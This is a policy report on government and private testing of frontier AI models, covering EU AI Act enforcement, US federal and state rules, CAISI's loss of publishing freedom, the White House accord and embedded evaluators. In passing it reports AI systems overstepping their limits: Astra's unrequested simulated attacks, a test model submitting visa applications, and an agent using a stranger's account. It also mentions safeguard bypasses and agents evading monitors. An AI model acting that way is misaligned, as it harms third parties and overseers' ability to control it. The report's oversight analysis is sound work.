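A signatory agrees to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life. Pistillo notes that the signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds those risks acceptable. In addition to running its own tests, it agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. It can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception could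 matter a great deal, because few organisations can do the work.

The code allows evaluators to be private, so they can test a model before release without the AI Office getting access to it. The Office normally receives the developer's report on the model by the time the model goes on the market, which is usually too late for the Office to repeat a test before launch.

According to Christoph, the Commission has told companies that don't sign the code to expect more requests for information. Even without signing, Meta must comply with the Act if it offers a powerful model in Europe.

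### The first information requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests by then, so the earlier date is more likely.

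Although the requests were titled "Simple request for information", Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to answer them, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. The Act makes "simple" requests optional for some other products, where a company risks a fine only if it replies with false information.

One set of requests covered safety and security, specifically how developers protect their models, monitor them after release and arrange independent outside evaluations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

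News reports have sometimes merged the two sets. For example, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the 30-odd companies as answering questions about safety, but if Mondaq's account is right, far fewer may have had to explain their safety tests. Arab48 also reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing the answers, including some from Chinese companies, and had found no company in breach.

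In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a fine or of the Commission using Article 92 to get access to a model.

This slow start is at least partly deliberate. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with developers as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers in reserve. The Commission moved faster when it began enforcing its law on large online platforms. It opened formal proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year, according to Christoph.

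### The American reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly had a compulsory reporting system for frontier models. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, powerful models with possible military or security uses. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

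The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23. Companies had to report three things:

- their training plans and how they protected the training process
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- the results of safety tests, including tests for help with biological weapons and for finding software flaws

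Through this duty, the government could therefore learn about a model long before release. But the duty did not require a company to hand over the model, delay a launch or get approval. If a company ran a weak biological test and found nothing, the government would receive that reassuring result but have no way to repeat the test. The order set no penalty of its own and left enforcement to the Defense Production Act.

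In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalised it. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order, ending the reporting duty less than 15 months after it was created.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

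SB 53 also covers some models before release. Large developers have to assess the catastrophic risks of using a frontier model inside the company, and they regularly send the state a summary. California could therefore learn of a danger before the public has access to the model. But the summary is the company's own account, and the law doesn't give state officials a way to test the model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Developers have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws give the state information from the company but not access to the model.

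Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits by private auditors from outside the company, starting in 2028. A yearly audit is a poor substitute for a test before release, since a developer may launch several models between audits. Auditors can do useful work without access to a model, such as checking whether staff followed the company's safety plan, but that won't reveal whether the plan missed a dangerous ability.

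Two other California proposals, both from 2025, dealt with who would check AI models. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. In these forms, neither proposal would have given government testers access to models.

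States would have trouble going much further, because they mostly lack the secret knowledge needed to test for weapons risks. A state could still require a developer to submit its model to CAISI before selling it in that state, but CAISI would have to agree to test it.

### Bills in Congress

The clearest federal proposal for compulsory testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and ban developers from releasing an advanced model unless they take part. Developers would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. Those that broke the rules would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

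Unlike the state laws, that bill, which has not become law, would give a government tester the model before release. The testing would fall to the Energy Department, whose nuclear weapons laboratories already protect some of the country's most sensitive secrets. But the department has much less public experience of testing commercial chatbots than CAISI does.

Other bills would establish CAISI in law without requiring developers to cooperate. The Future of AI Innovation Act, for example, would have done so under the institute's earlier name. A Senate committee approved it in July 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended. No later bill of this kind had passed by May 2026.

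A statute for CAISI could protect its budget and leadership from a change of president, but companies could still refuse to show it their models unless the law also required testing. A testing mandate that didn't protect the office could require developers to submit models to a team that had lost its staff. The Brennan Center argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them.

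### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordering the company to stop exporting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and to prevent foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the administration feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could get the models and use them for cyberattacks.

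The order came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which helps explain why the order applied to users in California as well as in China. Wilful violations of export controls can lead to a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. In response to the order, Anthropic shut down both models for about two and a half weeks, until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

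It isn't clear whether any US agency tested the models before their release on 9 June. Anthropic's agreement with CAISI allowed such testing, and the press reported in June that Anthropic had submitted its latest models, but neither Anthropic nor CAISI has publicly confirmed a pre-release test of these two. The separate testing scheme under the June order was not yet running. UK AISI had early access to the models, but the method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that alarmed the administration became known only after release.

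Export controls are therefore an effective way to stop the use of a model, but they give the government little help in finding out what it can do. The letter did not depend on a published test or a defined threshold, and it is not known to have required Anthropic to give the government a copy of the model for testing. It could also affect only products that an American company still controls, not weights that a company has already published.

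Anthropic disputed the decision but not the idea that the government should be able to stop a release. It said the power should be part of a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". With its product offline, Anthropic had an interest in criticising the process, but the criticism is hard to dismiss because the government published no standard that Fable 5 had failed or had to meet to return.

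### Should access be compulsory?

Compulsory testing would fix the main weakness of the voluntary agreements, which is that a developer can stay out or withhold a particular model from testing. A requirement passed by Congress would also be harder for a new president to cancel than one set by executive order. These advantages are substantial, but they depend on how well the law deals with delays, leaks and the shortage of skilled testers.

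Dele​ys hurt developers when competitors release models every few months. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, defended the shorter window in the June order by saying that "every day counts", according to Global Government Forum. A law could limit delays by giving testers a fixed period, such as two weeks, after which the developer could release the model unless the government found a specific serious danger. Otherwise, a slow or understaffed agency could hold up a release without ever deciding that anything was wrong.

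The Fable 5 case shows that delays can happen even without a formal test. The company had an unexpected shutdown after launch, which probably disrupted customers more than a planned wait of the same length would have. But a mandatory test might not have prevented the shutdown, since UK AISI's early access did not uncover the bypass before launch. The better argument for a law is that it could have required the government to give reasons and meet deadlines once someone reported the problem.

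The risk of leaks depends mostly on what testers receive, and is greatest when they receive the model's weights. The EU's regulation requires access to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission should not ask for weights when an online connection would do. Letting the Commission switch off the developer's logs keeps the test questions secret, but it also removes one of the developer's main ways of noticing misuse of a tester's account. The Commission would therefore need equally good records of its own.

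The shortage of skilled testers is the most serious objection. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the most advanced models as small and the supply of independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Britain, by contrast, has more than 100 technical staff but no power to demand a model. UK AISI has published detailed findings on unreleased models, while the AI Office has not yet published any. This suggests that skill and good relations with developers have so far mattered more than legal power.

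That comparison is less favourable to voluntary access than it first appears, because the EU's powers were only four months old in early December 2026 and Britain had lost access to an important model in September at another government's request. A legal duty would not have made Anthropic's position easy, but it would have given Britain more to bargain with than an appeal to goodwill.

A law can also protect the developer from the government. Before the European Commission fines a company under the AI Act, it has to send the company preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to respond and let its lawyers and experts see the evidence. The company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. These steps would be too slow if a model were already helping someone break into a power station, which is why the Commission also has its emergency power. In an ordinary disagreement about whether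 a test result is serious, the steps give a developer far more protection than Anthropic had when it received Lutnick's letter.

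## Publication of results, political control and private evaluators

When a government tests a model, the developer almost always learns the results, because it has to fix whatever the testers found. Others may learn them from the testers or the developer, or not at all. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, while UK AISI continued to publish detailed results for models from the same American companies.

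### How a result reaches the public

Suppose testers find that an unreleased model can coach a novice through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. They would normally tell the developer straight away, as CAISI did when it broke into ChatGPT Agent. If their assessment relies on classified knowledge, however, they might be able to tell the company that an answer is dangerous but not which part of it is correct.

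Some other agencies may know just as early, because their specialists helped run the test through the TRAINS Taskforce. In Britain, intelligence staff reportedly had access to Mythos Preview through UK AISI. An agency that took no part in the test has to wait to be briefed.

The finding might then appear in the system card, but the developer writes the card and decides what to include. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks in its system card but left them out of its launch announcement. Readers can't easily tell what a developer has left out when the testers publish nothing themselves. With CAISI's reports halted, for example, Anthropic was readers' only source for CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards.

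Lawmakers can also ask for the finding. A letter from one member of Congress doesn't oblige an agency to answer, but a committee can summon officials or demand documents. UK AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1.

| Where the result goes | Who can hold back a CAISI result | Who can hold back a UK AISI result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | CAISI, if the details are classified | UK AISI, for the same reason |
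| Other agencies | CAISI and the officials who direct it | UK AISI and its ministry |
| The system card | The developer | The developer |
| Lawmakers | The Commerce Department and the White House | The ministry |
| The public | White House officials, who reportedly did so in June 2026 | The ministry, in principle |

Most of the British entries are inferences from UK AISI's position inside a ministry, since ministers can normally tell their officials to withhold a report. Ministers seem to have given the institute a good deal of freedom, judging by what it has published, which includes accounts of its own failure in the July 2026 incident and of Astra's unrequested attacks, though any reports that ministers blocked would not be in the public record.

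Developers may also have some say over publication. The agreements are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may review either institute's report, delay it or ask for passages to be removed.

### The halt of CAISI's reports

CAISI had published assessments of individual models before June 2026, including an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025 and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It had said less about American models. NIST referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own posts for details of its security work with the two companies in 2025.

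On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the president's order from the previous week. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which does not confirm or explain the instruction.

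The *Journal* linked the pause to officials' growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This concern is a good reason to withhold a working attack or the wording of a question about pathogens, but a weaker reason to withhold a score, since UK AISI publishes success rates for the same companies' models.

The need to carry out the order explains a short pause in publishing better than a long one. Officials finished the order's testing framework by the August deadline, but CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The administration may consider the work unfinished, since the NSA would not confirm in late August that the scheme was fully running.

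Rivalry between departments may also have played a part. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the *Journal* described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. If another group was taking over the testing, its leaders would have had a reason to want CAISI quiet, whatever they thought about the security risk. The public evidence doesn't show how much this mattered.

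Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the halt within three weeks. Budd (2026) addressed his letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director. He sent only a copy to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI, so he evidently thought the decision lay with the White House. Budd supported the NSA's new role and wanted it to work with CAISI. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would allow some results to stay secret.

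Budd's argument was mostly about competition. He wrote that published tests help American researchers and companies improve their work and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His office released the letter on 30 June in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*. Members of Congress asked more questions in August, according to the Associated Press. The reports had still not resumed by November.

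The halt does not seem to have covered every Chinese model. CAISI's website includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released a week after the reported instruction, and in July CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3. If officials intended this exception, the government is publishing results about foreign competitors while withholding those about American products. A hospital choosing between a Chinese and an American model could then read about the weaknesses of only the Chinese one.

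CAISI could publish much less than a full report and still be useful. For each American model, it could list the test dates, the version it received, the subjects covered and whether its testers finished. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this, but readers could at least check a developer's claim that the government had tested a model and see which models CAISI had missed.

### CAISI's directors, budget and reporting line

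The White House had intervened at CAISI before the halt. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as director on a Monday in April 2026, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* report based on unnamed sources, says that officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration.

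The White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to *Post* reporting relayed in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A government might reasonably worry about a director judging a former employer's products, but the usual remedy is to keep that person out of decisions about the company. It would also have been better to raise the concern before hiring Burns. The next candidate who has worked at a frontier developer may conclude that the job depends on the president's current opinion of that developer. That would make recruiting harder, because many of the people who best understand these models have worked at the companies that build them.

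Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over as CAISI director about a week after the news of Burns's removal. He left in July, after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and was already assessing candidates for the permanent post. He was still doing both jobs in November.

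CAISI's budget of $10 million a year limits what any director could do. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Staffing is probably a greater constraint than computing in much of this work. Running a model on UK AISI's hardest simulated network was cheap, but building the network took months. CAISI can also borrow experts and equipment from other agencies, so comparing its budget with UK AISI's somewhat exaggerates the gap between them.

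The White House's role in running CAISI has grown. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that in about April 2026 Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the office with him. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays both claims. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

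In November, two unnamed former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the October plan described differently, or a looser arrangement that covers more people. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI. Either way, the change revealed an authority that Cairncross had already used in June, when he helped stop the reports.

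Important findings can also bypass CAISI altogether. Amazon is both a competitor and a business partner of Anthropic. When it had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, its point of contact was Bessent, a Cabinet member who doesn't directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a finding by Amazon's researchers. The government's own testers, by contrast, could not publish their results.

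### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump added another layer of coordination on 4 October 2026, when he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders report to him and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are:

- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
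- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency

None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The Force is a committee for coordinating policy, and its published tasks don't include testing models. Clayton and Cairncross run its working group on the White House accord. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems.

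Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. At the same meeting the leaders agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models. They discussed no new laws or rules.

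Developers might be nervous about the warning system. The Force's leaders have told them that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Anthropic is fighting the Pentagon in court, and it would send its warnings to a system that a senior Pentagon official built. Ferguson's agency can sue companies for misleading claims about their products. Firm treatment may get companies to report faster, but fear of punishment could also lead them to describe problems as narrowly as they can.

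Warnings from developers don't replace government tests, because a company can report only what it has noticed. UK AISI found Astra's attacks on simulated software projects by designing a test to look for them. The Force could make such tests more useful by requiring someone to act on the results. No public document yet explains how a CAISI finding would reach the Force.

### Greater influence or political control

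CAISI's move towards the White House could strengthen the office. The June order gave CAISI no leading role in testing for cyber capability and gave its parent agency only a consulting role. An official who sits near Cairncross can warn him about a model within an hour, whereas a finding that must pass through NIST and the Commerce Department may arrive after the launch. Supporters told the Associated Press that the change could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. If coordination with the Commerce Department was as bad as the White House official said, leaving CAISI where it was would also have caused problems.

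Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Officials could also exaggerate a finding about a company they dislike. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that risk easy to imagine, although CAISI's reported verdict on Fable 5's safeguards favoured the company while the government had its product suspended. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI result in either direction.

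Control over publication is much better documented. An official who stops every report on American models doesn't have to alter any of them, and outsiders can't tell whether the results were good or bad. People inside the government may be completely honest despite the halt, but it removes the main way outsiders could have noticed dishonesty. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the agency that she hopes for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in this role. Their political independence would be less useful to the public if they could report only in private.

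Amos Toh of the Brennan Center makes a different criticism. He says that putting Clayton and Michael in charge presents model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, so harm to consumers, privacy and civil rights gets less attention (fuller text of the Associated Press story, in HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). This fairly describes the government's current priorities. But CAISI's agreements and taskforce had concentrated on national security well before the Force existed, so the new leaders mostly reinforced an existing emphasis.

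The evidence so far points more to political control of CAISI than to greater influence for it. The White House has removed a director, stopped reports and taken over part of the management, and CAISI has not publicly received a larger budget or a stronger legal role. More money for CAISI, or a CAISI report criticising an important American model, would be good evidence to the contrary. A statute would help protect the office from the next change of policy, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for Congress to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST. But permanence would not give CAISI a right to publish unless Congress also wrote that right into the law.

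### The auditors in the White House accord

The administration has meanwhile encouraged companies to arrange their own checks. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Under the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises four things:

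- controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company fixes any problems

The outside auditor mainly examines the company's controls rather than testing the model. An auditor might confirm that a company's monitoring software raises an alarm whenever an agent tries to reach the internet. Someone would have to attack the software to find out whether the agent can evade it. The accord mentions evaluators as well as auditors, so its wording is broad enough to include such an attack, but it doesn't require one before each release.

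The auditor's results go to the board committee, and the quoted terms don't require anyone to send them to CAISI, Congress or the public. A conscientious board could act on a bad report, for example by delaying a launch, and its members may be more willing to listen to an auditor whose findings stay private. But outsiders would see only that the company had hired an auditor, and could infer very little from that about the findings.

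On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. The auditor could therefore start a month before the standards exist. Each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January. In September the companies had only made promises, and the administration had not explained how it would follow them up. The dates are an improvement, but the accord still has no penalty for a company that misses them.

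A company can take part in one kind of check and not another. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no known testing agreement with CAISI, while Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but hasn't signed the accord. Meta could therefore choose and pay an auditor this winter without giving government testers access to its unreleased models.

The accord could matter in court even though no one can enforce it directly. Arnold & Porter point out that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If a model causes harm and its developer never hired an outside auditor, an injured person's lawyer could ask why the developer failed to take a step that six competitors had accepted. The signatories also acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law at some point.

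### Private and embedded evaluators

Private evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research already do some of the work that governments do. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly committed the company to go further and have *embedded* evaluators, outsiders who work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

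An embedded evaluator could watch training runs and see problems that a week of testing before launch would miss. Anthropic noticed the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview while its own staff were using the model. An outside evaluator present at that stage could read the records and ask the engineers what had happened before the company decided how to describe it.

Access to complete records would be especially useful for testing agents. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate them, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check whether the booking is correct, he told the Associated Press, but a tester who doesn't read every step can miss a serious mistake. The agent might, for instance, have used a stranger's account to get the right ticket. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world, so two auditors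 could examine the same company and reasonably reach different conclusions.

An evaluator working inside a company also depends on it every day for computers, passes and cooperation, and may hope for a job there later. The promise would be worth more with a fixed contract that the company could not cancel after a bad finding. It would also help if evaluators could publish without the company's permission, after a short delay for it to remove trade secrets and instructions that an attacker could use.

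The developer normally decides what access a private evaluator gets. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit that access or stop using an evaluator altogether. Developers can also choose among firms, so an auditor known for severe reports may lose the next contract to a competitor. A nonprofit funded by donations avoids part of this problem but still needs the developer to provide the model.

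An audit can have value even if the audited company pays for it. Public companies in the United States pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law requires those audits, a board committee supervises the auditor, investors can read the auditor's opinion, and an oversight body inspects the audit firms. The White House accord includes only one of these safeguards, the board committee.

Evaluators can also show independence by refusing to give a verdict, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. A firm paid to deliver an audit by a deadline might have found it harder to refuse.

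The government could also pay outside assessors. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends for the NSA's secret testing scheme could assess models for CAISI too. They would still depend on the officials who renewed their contracts and would need an agreement or a law to get a model before release.

Private evaluators are therefore useful alongside government testing but would be a poor substitute for it. They can bring skills that CAISI lacks and sometimes get more time. But they generally can't use classified information about weapons, and they have no authority to warn a power company or coordinate repairs across hospitals. Toh argues that letting companies police their own models without settling the government's role weakens independent checks. Private evaluators could sensibly follow a model through training and internal use, while government specialists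 test for weapons risks and publish enough for outsiders to check the work of both.

### Comparing their independence

An evaluator can be independent of a developer but dependent on a government, or the reverse. Five questions help separate these two kinds of dependence: who chooses the tests, how deep the access goes, how long it lasts, who pays, and who decides what to publish.

| Question | CAISI | UK AISI | Private evaluators |
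|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests? | CAISI and partner agencies, under Commerce Department and White House direction | UK AISI, within its ministry's priorities | The evaluator and the developer, by agreement |
| How deep is the access? | The developer decides; has included a version with fewer refusals | The developer decides; has included a model's full reasoning | The developer decides |
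| How long does it last? | 7 days for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 3 working days for Opus 4.6, 8 days for Opus 4.5 | About 21 days for METR with GPT-5 |
| Who pays? | The US government, $10 million a year | The British government, £66 million a year | Developers, donors or governments |
| Who decides what to publish? | White House officials stopped its reports | UK AISI and its ministry | Depends on the contract; auditors under the accord report to the board |

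None of the testers in the table's three columns is fully independent. In each case, the developer decides how deep the access goes and largely controls how long the tester has, so moving a voluntary test from a government office to a private firm wouldn't remove the developer's control over either. METR's long testing window for GPT-5 shows that a company can allow more time when it wants to, but few companies disclose these periods, so it is unclear whether private evaluators usually get more time than government offices.

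Neither CAISI nor UK AISI needs fees from the companies it tests, but both depend on those companies for access to the next model, which gives the companies leverage as fees would. CAISI also has so little funding that it may have to choose cheap tests or borrow staff from agencies with their own interests in a model. UK AISI is better able to design a difficult test, as it did with Zero Energy.

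The two institutes differ most clearly in what they publish. UK AISI's reports let other researchers look for mistakes, such as the router error in Zero Energy that the institute disclosed. CAISI may test just as carefully, but outsiders can't check reports it doesn't publish. UK AISI can publish results only for models it receives, so the White House limited what the British public could learn when it asked companies in September to hold back new models.

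The Government Accountability Office, which covertly tested public chatbots, does better than any of them on every question except depth of access, since it had only the access an ordinary user gets. It works for Congress, so the White House could not order it to stay quiet.
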